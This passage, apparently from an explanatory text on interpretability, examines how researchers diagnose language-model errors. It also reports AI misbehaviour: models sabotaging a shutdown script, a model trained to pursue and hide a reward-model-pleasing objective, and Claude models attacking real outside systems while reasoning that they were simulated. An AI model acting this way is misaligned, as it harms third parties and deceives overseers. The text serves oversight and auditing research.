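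Fixing the predictions in advance prevents this kind of search, but the predictions must also differ from those of a rival explanation. The insurer's claims might have mentioned violas as well as violins, and the directions for the two words probably lie close together. Both explanations would then predict that "viola" makes a letter urgent, so testing that word would not distinguish between them.

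## Does an account of how a model succeeds explain its errors?

Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking that the circuit still gives the right answers. A circuit can pass this test and still be useless for diagnosing an error, because it may not reproduce the error. Suppose a team wants to understand why a model misclassifies the violin letter. The team finds a small set of components that sorts the company's letters almost as well as the full model, but correctly marks the violin letter as routine. The team can use these components to explain how the model sorts letters, but not to study the error, since the components don't make it.

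How often an account of a model's successes also explains its errors depends on where the errors come from. If the usual mechanism produces an error because the input is misleading, the account should cover it. But some errors may come from influences that hardly matter when the model is right. A compact circuit will tend to leave those influences out, because omitting them barely lowers its score on the usual tests.

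### A circuit for naming the right person

The best-known circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The next word should be "Sara", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues described the circuit in 2022, in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. It uses 26 of them, and works roughly like this:

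1. Heads at the second "Courtney" detect that the name has already appeared.
2. Inhibition heads pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it changes the queries of later heads so that they attend less to "Courtney".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Sara", and raise its score as the next word.

A few further heads lower the score of the name they attend to, and others act as backups for the name movers.

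The usual measure of such a circuit is faithfulness. For each prompt, let m be the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one, so that a negative m is an error. Then

F = (m̄_circuit − m̄_empty) / (m̄_model − m̄_empty)

The bars stand for averages over many prompts, and "empty" means that the experimenter ablates every component that could belong to a circuit. Suppose the model has margins of +5 and −1 on two prompts, the circuit has +3 and +1, and the empty circuit averages zero. The model and the circuit both average 2, so F is a perfect 1, even though the model gets the second prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right.

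Faithfulness can also exceed 1, which is a warning sign for anyone diagnosing errors because it means that the circuit scores higher on the task than the full model (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026).

### Scoring the mistakes separately

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured separately how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model when the model is right, and how often it gives the same wrong answer when the model is wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The team compared the published circuit with circuits from three automatic search methods, using mean ablation, which replaces activations outside the circuit with their averages over similar prompts.

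| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names, so when the model picks the wrong one and a circuit disagrees, the circuit has picked the right one. A one-line program that always picked the name mentioned once would score 100 per cent in the third column and zero in the fourth. The circuits behave much more like that program than like GPT-2 small. An overall agreement rate would hide this, because the program would match the model on 99.1 per cent of all prompts.

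All three search methods scored circuits on how closely they matched the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts the model got wrong. However, only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used in the searches were errors, so reproducing them would have done little to improve a circuit's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search. Agreement with the model on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

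The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits reproduce them poorly in other tasks either. On a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 model got 38 per cent of the prompts used in the circuit search wrong. Yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's connections reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

### Close calls and other settings where the gap shrinks

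Defenders of these circuits could reply that errors occur when two names have nearly equal scores. Any small influence can then determine which name the model picks, and no compact circuit can include every small influence. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer that the model had reached by a similar margin.

On the science questions, the reply holds up fairly well. A circuit with 2 per cent of a Llama model's connections reproduced 80.0 per cent of correct answers overall, but only 46.7 per cent of the close correct answers. It reproduced 54.9 per cent of the errors, so it was no worse on errors than on equally close correct answers. In the naming task, however, the published circuit matched 94.9 per cent of the close correct answers and only 14.8 per cent of the errors. This comparison has a weakness, because a circuit that simply solves the task will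 match every correct answer, however close, without reproducing any of the competition between the names.

The gap also depends on what replaces the ablated components. When the team used activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, the published circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent. Some of the increase in reproduced errors is probably due to chance, since randomly disturbing a close choice between two names will often produce the wrong one.

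One circuit did reproduce many errors as well as correct answers. It came from a four-layer network that fills in the documentation of Python functions by choosing the next argument name from 14 candidates. Under mean ablation, the EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4 per cent of the network's errors and 65.6 per cent of its correct answers. With 14 candidates, chance can explain few of the matching errors. A compact circuit can therefore reproduce many of a network's errors, although this one failed to reproduce about a third of the errors and a third of the correct answers.

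### Restoring the missing heads

If a circuit doesn't reproduce an error that the full model makes, the cause may lie in components the researchers left out. Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by adding heads back to the published naming circuit. They considered 3,574 additions, each a single head at one position in the sentence, and searched for a small set that would reproduce the model's errors without losing its correct answers. They settled on 63 additions.

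They then tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on errors and fell by only 0.41 percentage points on correct answers. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors, so adding any heads helps somewhat, but these 63 helped far more. They also tried biasing the original circuit's output towards the repeated name, which lowered agreement on correct answers by the same amount but reproduced only 20.4 per cent of the errors.

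The sentence about Sara and Courtney is one of the recovered errors. GPT-2 small outputs "Courtney", while the published circuit outputs "Sara". In the extended circuit, restored heads read the word "bone" and alter what the inhibition heads pick up from the second "Courtney". This changes the signal that steers the name movers away from "Courtney", so they attend to that name more and copy it. The published circuit already included these name movers, but they received a cleaner signal there than they do in the full model.

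The team checked this route on all 137 errors that the extension added. Copying just the altered inhibition signal into the published circuit made it choose the wrong name in 120 of them. In the extended circuit, replacing what the restored heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack" brought back the right name in 107 cases. When the team repeated the swap but held the inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence ran through the inhibition heads and some took another route. Nobody yet knows which property of the object matters.

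In a smaller group of errors, five heads in the first layer changed how the model represented the correct name, which made it harder for the name movers to retrieve. Copying this change alone into the published circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These traces cover only errors that the extension could reproduce. The 120 cases make up just over half of the 225 errors in the test, and another 56 errors remain unaccounted for. Reproducing an error is also necessary but not sufficient for explaining it, since the complete network reproduces all its own errors without explaining them.

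*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) had already warned that a circuit can be faithful without being complete. This mattered in practice in the naming experiment, where the published circuit did not reproduce most of the errors, and the search that recovered them needed examples of those errors.

### Familiar names and invented facts

Some accounts of how a model succeeds also explain its failures. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku comes to answer or decline a factual question. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised and declined to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it.

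The team traced the first word of each reply back through the model's features. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", is active by default in any conversation with a user. A second group responds to familiar names and topics and suppresses the first. Jordan's name activates this second group, so the model answers, but Batkin's name does not, so the model refuses by default.

This account of correct behaviour also suggests how the model could go wrong. The model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about that person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he had not written. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the familiarity features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them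 strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model refused.

Interventions on other prompts fit the same mechanism. Boosting the familiarity features for Batkin made the model name a sport apparently at random, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found similar directions in other models, and steering with them could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. The sparse autoencoders used to find these directions were trained on models without chat training, yet the directions also controlled refusal in the chat versions, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism for recognising names.

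Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Turning on the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The account explains why the model answered when it should have declined, which is what a developer would need to know to reduce invented facts. It explains in less detail why the model chose that particular paper, beyond the paper being a plausible guess for a researcher in that field, so the diagnosis is incomplete by the standard of reproducing the exact wrong answer.

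### Arithmetic by partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama3-8B and three other language models complete arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models use many neurons that each apply a rough rule, rather than a step-by-step method like the one children learn. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as an even first number.

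An invented example shows how such rules could combine. One rule favours answers between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 candidates. Another favours numbers ending in 8, which puts 158, 168 and 178 ahead. A third rule has to separate those three, and if it responds too weakly, the model may answer 168.

The evidence that the rules produce correct answers is good. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. When the team disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy did not collapse because the remaining rules still supported the right answer.

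The explanation of the model's errors is much weaker than the explanation of its successes. Nikankin and colleagues found the circuit using only sums that the model got right, then compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones. They had suspected that the failed sums had too few associated rules, but those sums had slightly more associated neurons on average. Together, though, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support. The team did not intervene on the failed sums. We also can't predict from weak support for the right answer, say 158, whether the model will answer 168 or 157. Researchers could test the explanation by raising the activity of the underperforming neurons on failed sums and checking whether the right answers appear.

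*The Validation Gap* (2025) started from the errors instead and studied why language models overlook mistakes in worked arithmetic. If a solution contains "5 + 8 = 16" and concludes that Jane has 16 apples, a model may accept it because the two 16s match. The study traced this to "consistency heads", which compare the numbers in a solution with each other but do not check the calculation. It patched a small set of these heads, with six randomly chosen heads as a control, and reports that the consistency heads govern whether the model detects the error. As with familiar names, the mechanism relies on a sensible cue that usually accompanies a correct answer.

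### Three explanations for 9.11

Many language models have wrongly ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.8. In October 2024, the research organisation Transluce used this error to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that groups a model's active neurons by the kind of text that activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the comparison activated neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8. An account of how models compare numbers would not have led anyone to look for neurons associated with Bible verses, but when the team switched such neurons off, the model gave the right answer.

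*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) diagnoses the same error in the same model differently. The model failed every time with a question-and-answer prompt layout and never with a plainer one. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a working run into a failing run corrected the answer, and copying it in the other direction produced the error. Copying whole layers produced gibberish.

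Sandoval first suspected that the layout's words and markers caused the error. They took up 75.6 per cent of layer 10's attention output in failing runs and 59.4 per cent in working ones, but changing their share made no difference. Steering eight neurons that were more active in failing runs did not correct the error either. These were different neurons from Transluce's, so the result does not refute the explanation based on Bible verses.

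The repair in layer 10 deserves some caution. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes out of 1,000, but the model ran at a setting where the same prompt should always produce the same answer, so the repetitions add little evidence. The paper's appendix also contradicts the main text by giving a question-and-answer prompt as its example of the layout that works. Only two of the five pairs of numbers produced the error, and the repair worked for 9.8 and 9.11 but not for 10.9 and 10.11. The evidence for the claim that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers therefore comes from a single pair in a single model.

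A third explanation, from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the tokeniser causes the error. The tokeniser often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is bigger than 9.

Sandoval's other pairs count against this as a complete explanation. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25, although 12 is bigger than 7 and 25 is bigger than 4. These pairs are also a problem for the Bible-verse explanation, because 8:12 comes after 8:7. The tokeniser splits the numbers much the same way in every layout, so it cannot explain why the model fails with some layouts but not others. An association with the September 11 attacks would explain why 9.11 is special but not why the model fails on 10.11. The three explanations could each describe part of one mechanism. For example,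 the layout might determine how strongly the associations with dates and verses affect the comparison.

### Web agents that invent buttons

All these errors occur in short prompts with one clear answer. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried the same tools on a more realistic failure. They had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct carry out tasks on live websites, such as finding a particular used car. At each step, the model received a list of available actions and had to choose one. In 32.6 per cent of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, often a search box that the page did not have.

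A linear probe on the last token of the prompt could often detect these inventions before the model had written anything. It ranked an invented action above a valid one 80 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.80). Steering the model along a probe's direction turned 85 per cent of the inventions into valid actions, but it also turned 7 per cent of valid actions into inventions.

If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would cut the inventions from about 675 to 200, and roughly half of the 200 would be caused by the steering. "Valid" also means only that the action was on the list, so it may not have been a sensible choice.

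The direction evidently reflects both invention and the format of the actions, so it is not a general signal for invention. When the team presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, steering corrected only 58 per cent of the inventions and still disrupted 7 per cent of valid actions.

Attempts to find the responsible components did much worse. The best combination, which amplified the attention heads in one layer and weakened three feed-forward blocks, corrected 8.9 per cent of inventions. Strongly amplifying a single feed-forward block could make a valid action invalid, but this often failed to reproduce the model's natural errors, because it produced a meaningless string of characters instead of a plausible label such as "Search make, model, or keyword".

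Aghzal and colleagues also lacked a good comparison. Valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so they could not copy activations between two nearly identical runs. When they made pairs by deleting the model's chosen action from the list, the model invented a replacement only 38 per cent of the time, and the two runs had usually diverged by the next step. Scrambling the list showed that the list influenced the invented actions, but did not show which of its properties mattered. The source varied even for valid actions, because in about half of them the model had used the same page element before and could recover it from its history.

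### What the successful diagnoses have in common

The clearest diagnoses came from comparing matched cases. The Batson and Karpathy cases differ in little besides how familiar the name is, and the "bone" and "snack" cases differ by one word. The team had no such pairs for the web agent, so although it could predict and often correct the agent's errors, it did not find what triggered them.

Whether an account of success explained the errors also depended on the kind of error. The familiarity features and the consistency heads work the same way whether the model is right or wrong. They track a stand-in for what matters (a known name, or two matching numbers), and the model errs when the stand-in is misleading. An account of success that identifies the stand-in therefore already predicts the failure. The naming errors are different because the object of the sentence has no useful role in choosing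 the name, so a circuit built to preserve correct answers need not include it. Unintended couplings are by definition unnecessary for the task, so they should more often be of this kind.

A fair test between the two views would fix the circuits before anyone scores them on errors:

1. Find one circuit using only prompts that the model answers correctly, and another of the same size using its errors as well.
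2. Run both on new prompts with many possible wrong answers, such as subtraction, and count how often each gives the model's exact wrong answer.
3. Compare the results with those of random circuits of the same size, and with a simple tilt in the output.
4. In the full model, remove the influence that a circuit blames for an error, and check that the right answer returns while equally close correct answers stay the same.

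If the first circuit reproduced errors as well as the second, explaining how the model succeeds would be enough to diagnose its errors. If only the second reproduced them well, researchers would have to study errors directly. If neither did, the errors would probably depend on too many small influences for a compact circuit to capture. In GPT-2 small, the increase from 14 to 75 per cent of errors reproduced supports the second outcome, but the extended circuit was also larger, and random additions alone reproduced up to 41 per cent. The web agent may be an example of the third outcome.

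For the violin letter, the company can start with whatever circuit it has for sorting letters. If that circuit also marks the letter as urgent, the investigator can trace the cause within it. If it marks the letter as routine, the investigator should restore the omitted components a few at a time until the error returns.

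## Is it necessary to look inside the model?

Restoring components to a circuit until an error returns requires access to the model's weights and a lot of work. The company with the violin letter might find the cause sooner by searching its training letters or rereading the instructions it gives the model. These are outside methods, which examine a model's training data, rewards, prompts and written output, whereas inside methods read or change its activations. Researchers disagree about how often outside methods are enough.

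The practical argument for not looking inside the model is that developers control the data, the rewards and the prompts, so they can use an explanation in those terms to decide what to change. The argument for looking inside is that different causes can produce the same output, and that a model's own account of why it acted may be wrong.

### OpenAI's goblin inquiry

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The inquiry relied on word counts, reward scores and training data:

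1. **Measuring the habit.** After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.
2. **Finding where it was concentrated.** The habit grew with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose prompt called for playful language. It produced only 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the "goblin" mentions.
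3. **Comparing rewards.** OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.
4. **Checking for spread.** OpenAI tracked the words over the course of training. As they became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.
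5. **Searching later training data.** The example answers used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be tics, but most of the frogs were legitimate.

The second step narrowed the search considerably. Those percentages mean that "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per response with the Nerdy personality as without it. A habit picked up from internet text should have been spread more evenly across personalities.

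OpenAI concludes that the reward started the habit and that a feedback loop may have strengthened it. Some of the playful answers that earned high rewards mentioned goblins. Developers then reused the model's answers as training examples, which made it even more likely to mention goblins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet its use of creature words rose again.

The reward comparison is good evidence because both answers came from the same task, so the subject cannot explain the difference in score. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and it might have scored higher for that playfulness. OpenAI could test this without looking inside the model by replacing only the word "goblin" in each answer and scoring it again.

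The fourth step gives a hint about what changed inside. A model with a score of s for a word gives it a probability of eˢ divided by a total over all possible words. If training adds δ to the score of a rare word, that total hardly changes, so the new probability is roughly

p′ ≈ e^δ p

A δ of 1.1 triples the probability, whatever it was before. In an invented example, the number of answers containing a word might rise from 30 to 90 in every 10,000 with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 3 without it. We would therefore expect the matching proportions if training had raised the word's score by about the same amount in both settings.

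Several internal changes could have done that. Training might have altered the output weights for the word, or strengthened a direction for a playful speaker that is partly active in every conversation. The reused answers could also have taught the model to use the word separately in each setting. The inquiry does not distinguish between these possibilities or explain why the model came to mention goblins in particular.

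OpenAI could remove the reward and filter the data without knowing the route. The route would matter more to someone who wanted to know what else the reward had changed. Counting words detects changes only in the words someone thinks to count, but a shift towards a playful speaker might also have affected how the model handles a serious question.

### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Studying a model from the outside can also show that a disturbing behaviour has an ordinary cause. In tests by the research group Palisade, some language models seemed to be trying to preserve themselves when they interfered with a script that was about to shut down their computer. They did this so that they could finish a set of problems.

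In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested a simpler explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown. The prompt told the models to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but it did not make clear which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models no longer resisted.

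A model that was trying to complete its task should comply once it knows that compliance matters more, while a model that was trying to preserve itself should still have a reason to resist. The experiment shows that the original behaviour is poor evidence of a tendency towards self-preservation. It does not rule out a weak tendency, because a clear instruction might override one.

### A hidden objective that four teams had to find

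A model whose fault is known in advance helps researchers find out which methods work. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest that used such a model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate.

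The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. Nothing connected the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models like them, so this was good evidence that the model had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. They also trained it never to admit this aim.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. They had to explain one of its odd behaviours and list the others that had the same cause. Three teams could search a representative sample of the training data. All three succeeded because they found the few documents about reward-model errors, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. The fourth team had no access to the data and failed.

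This result only weakly favours outside methods, because there were just four teams and they differed in their access to both the model and the data. The answer was also unusually easy to find, since a small set of documents explained everything. OpenAI's goblins, by contrast, came from a reward, and no document described the fault.

The best team looked inside the model, and one of its researchers needed only 90 minutes. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the sparse autoencoder features that became active until it found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. This method seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model, but Anthropic later found the crucial training documents just as well by using the same sentence to search the documents by meaning.

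Methods that look inside the model have a clearer advantage when an investigator starts out knowing only that the model has put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for similar text finds more recipes, which don't explain the chocolate. But some of the features active while the model writes the recipe are for reward-model errors, and switching these on and off showed that they cause the model to add the chocolate. An investigator working only from outside the model would have had little reason to connect recipes with reward models.

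Some methods exposed what the model had learned to conceal without looking inside it or using its training data. One team began the model's reply with a line from a supposed private scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models. In a later study of auditing techniques, researchers had the model write both the user's and the assistant's sides of a conversation. It had learned to conceal the information only when writing as the assistant, and when writing as the user it produced pointed questions about that information.

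### Attributing bad answers to features

Finding an active feature is not enough, because an active feature may have little effect on the answer. In December 2025, a team at OpenAI published a method that addresses this problem for misaligned answers, including those of models with emergent misalignment. It uses a sparse autoencoder and estimates how much each feature contributed to an answer:

contributionᵢ ≈ fᵢ (Dᵢ · ∇S)

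Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i, Dᵢ is its direction, and ∇S lists how fast the model's score for the answer rises as each activation increases. For example, a feature with a strength of 4 and an effect of 0.01 per unit contributes 0.04. A feature with a strength of 0.5 and an effect of 0.8 per unit contributes 0.4, ten times as much. Ranking the two by strength alone would wrongly put the first one ahead.

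The team compared these contributions between bad and good answers from the same model, then steered with the features that differed most. In the earlier search that found the toxic persona, Wang and colleagues had compared a model before and after fine-tuning. The newer method does not need an earlier copy of the model, so an investigator can use it without knowing which stage of training caused the problem. But steering is still necessary because the formula gives only a first-order estimate. The method also does not identify the training examples that gave the feature its influence.

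### Cybersecurity tests that reached real systems

The hardest case so far for both kinds of method began with four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Claude models working on cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorised access to real outside systems because a misconfiguration had connected the exercises to the internet. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access. Investigators had full records of what each model did, but still had to work out why the models continued despite signs that the systems were real.

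In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models. It relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes between actions, in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. In a longer assessment on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone. It based the revision mainly on the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5.

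The researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run, such as the result of a command, without anything that came before it. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled new evidence as real for only 1 per cent of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72 per cent and did not address the question for 27 per cent.

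The two figures are not quite comparable, because only the copies had to answer the question. But even among the actions where the original took a position, it labelled the evidence as real less than 2 per cent of the time.

A defender of the model could reply that it had good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it started out 99 to 1 in favour of one, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. If the outputs are independent, the odds in favour of a simulation after n of them are

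99 / 2ⁿ

After seven outputs the odds are 99 to 128, so a fair reasoner would already think the systems were probably real. The run lasted for more than 1,800 actions. The argument fails only for a perfect replica of the internet, because its outputs would look exactly like real ones. An internal research model in another of the incidents concluded that it was in such a replica.

In the second method, the researchers cut the transcript at a chosen point, inserted a follow-up question about whether the model's actions might affect real systems, and recorded the answer. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged possible real effects. By action 250 the figure was about 15 per cent, and it later fell almost to zero.

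It then jumped to about 40 per cent after one of the summaries replaced the earlier transcript. The model's weights had not changed, so its stated belief must have depended partly on the accumulated text. The answers also depended on the supposed reader. When the researchers described the reply as a private note, the model acknowledged possible harm 27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise.

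### Replaying a run from the middle

Follow-up questions still rely on the model's descriptions of itself. Researchers can instead study its behavior by resampling. They return to a point in the transcript, change part of the model's input or earlier output, and let it continue, repeating this many times to see whether its actions change.

If Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise because it believed that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it do so less often. At one decision point, the researchers added technical signs that the systems were real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went on to act outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, the same as before.

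This result is the strongest evidence against the July account, although belief still matters. A model can write that something might be real and still think it unlikely. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued with its original approach, though in 22 per cent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model apparently stopped only when it had almost no reason to doubt that the host was real.

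The researchers also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55 per cent when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and 40 per cent when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped.

Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a course of action because it has already been following it. Instructions might also lose force because they are further back in the text. Placing three turns of unrelated work after the reminder would help separate these explanations. Resampling has a general weakness here too, because every rerun inherits the harmful actions before the chosen point, so the results may partly reflect the model's tendency to continue them.

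Resampling also showed that incidents that looked similar had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The table shows how often the model continued to act on the company's system after different changes to the transcript.

| Addition to the transcript | Reruns that continued |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing a long-established business | 67% |
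| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all only reading |
| An operator's note forbidding access | 0% |

Opus 4.7's behaviour changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence of realism. The internal research model behaved differently. In the original run it stopped when it recognised a real company, but when the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. In that model, the written conclusion strongly influenced the action.

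### What the activations added

The researchers used two tools to check whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal state. A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in a paragraph of English, whereas a sparse autoencoder gives a list of feature strengths. The natural language autoencoder can confabulate, describing things that the activations do not represent. The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation just before a particular word in a large collection of text. A close match to the average for "perhaps" suggests that the model represents something like doubt. The T-lens produces single words, which can be hard to interpret.

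Both tools found faint signs of doubt. In sentences that called the environment simulated, one tool detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in a matched control, although the model had written no such words. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly called it simulated.

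The autoencoder also described the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalisations in 103 of the 2,430 cases where the model had called its actions harmless. One description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the description may only summarise the text.

A comparison with answers from the internal research model does not settle this. The researchers asked the model whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real. In 210 answers it said it would not but continued anyway, and 10 of these showed a stable sign of rationalisation. Answers in which it acknowledged that the targets were real and stopped showed no reliable sign of rationalisation. If these were the 15 other answers to the same question, this difference means little, because even if both groups had the same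 underlying rate, there would be about a 48 per cent chance of finding no sign in any of the 15.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive by itself and weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Both tools also only read activations, so they cannot show whether a representation of "real" affected the next action. The hazard signals that Basu's probes detected, for example, did not always affect the model's answers. To test for an effect, the researchers would have to strengthen or remove the representation and see whether the model's actions changed. The main findings about Mythos 5 would hold without either tool.

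### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic also applied the method that had worked for the goblins to these incidents. It searched Mythos 5's reinforcement learning for biased reasoning, in which a model finds arguments for ignoring a constraint or an unwelcome fact. A mild form appeared in about 2 to 3 per cent of training episodes. In about 0.025 per cent, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which was true in training. Neither became more common as training went on, so the rewards did not obviously reinforce the behaviour.

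In one experiment, researchers took a copy of the model saved midway through training and trained it with more exercises that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The median severity of biased reasoning in simulated tests fell from 6 to 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of the released model's training, and now considers that a mistake. The result shows that such exercises can reduce biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where that reasoning came from, and Anthropic found no single root cause.

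OpenAI's problem was easier in this respect because the word "goblin" can be searched for, and comparing answers with and without the word made one reward stand out. Biased reasoning has no fixed wording, so Anthropic had to use other language models to recognise it. The mild cases in training may also be largely unrelated to the severe one in the incident.

### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a separate incident, from its own testing in July 2026, to learn how alignment failures had contributed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) published its findings on the same day in October.

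*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the replays. Long tasks produce more text than a model can take in, so the system periodically replaces the earlier transcript with a summary. The AISI team edited the summary that came just before a harmful step against a software developer. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated setting or asked it direct questions.

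With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued in 25 of 25 reruns. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The AISI result looks more alarming because Anthropic's researchers had stopped Mythos 5 from following its original route with a single line. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line came immediately before the model's next action, while AISI's additions were in a summary that could end up many turns back. The reminder experiment showed how quickly information loses its effect as the model continues to act. But the incidents also differed in other ways, so only replaying one with the same sentence in different places could confirm that placement mattered.

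The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question. Six of the seven models the team compared often continued in situations where they said continuing would harm real people. When the question was only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for their conclusions about the developer. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the developer was simulated, although many human programmers use such files. It gave more invalid arguments than less capable models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would make it acceptable to continue.

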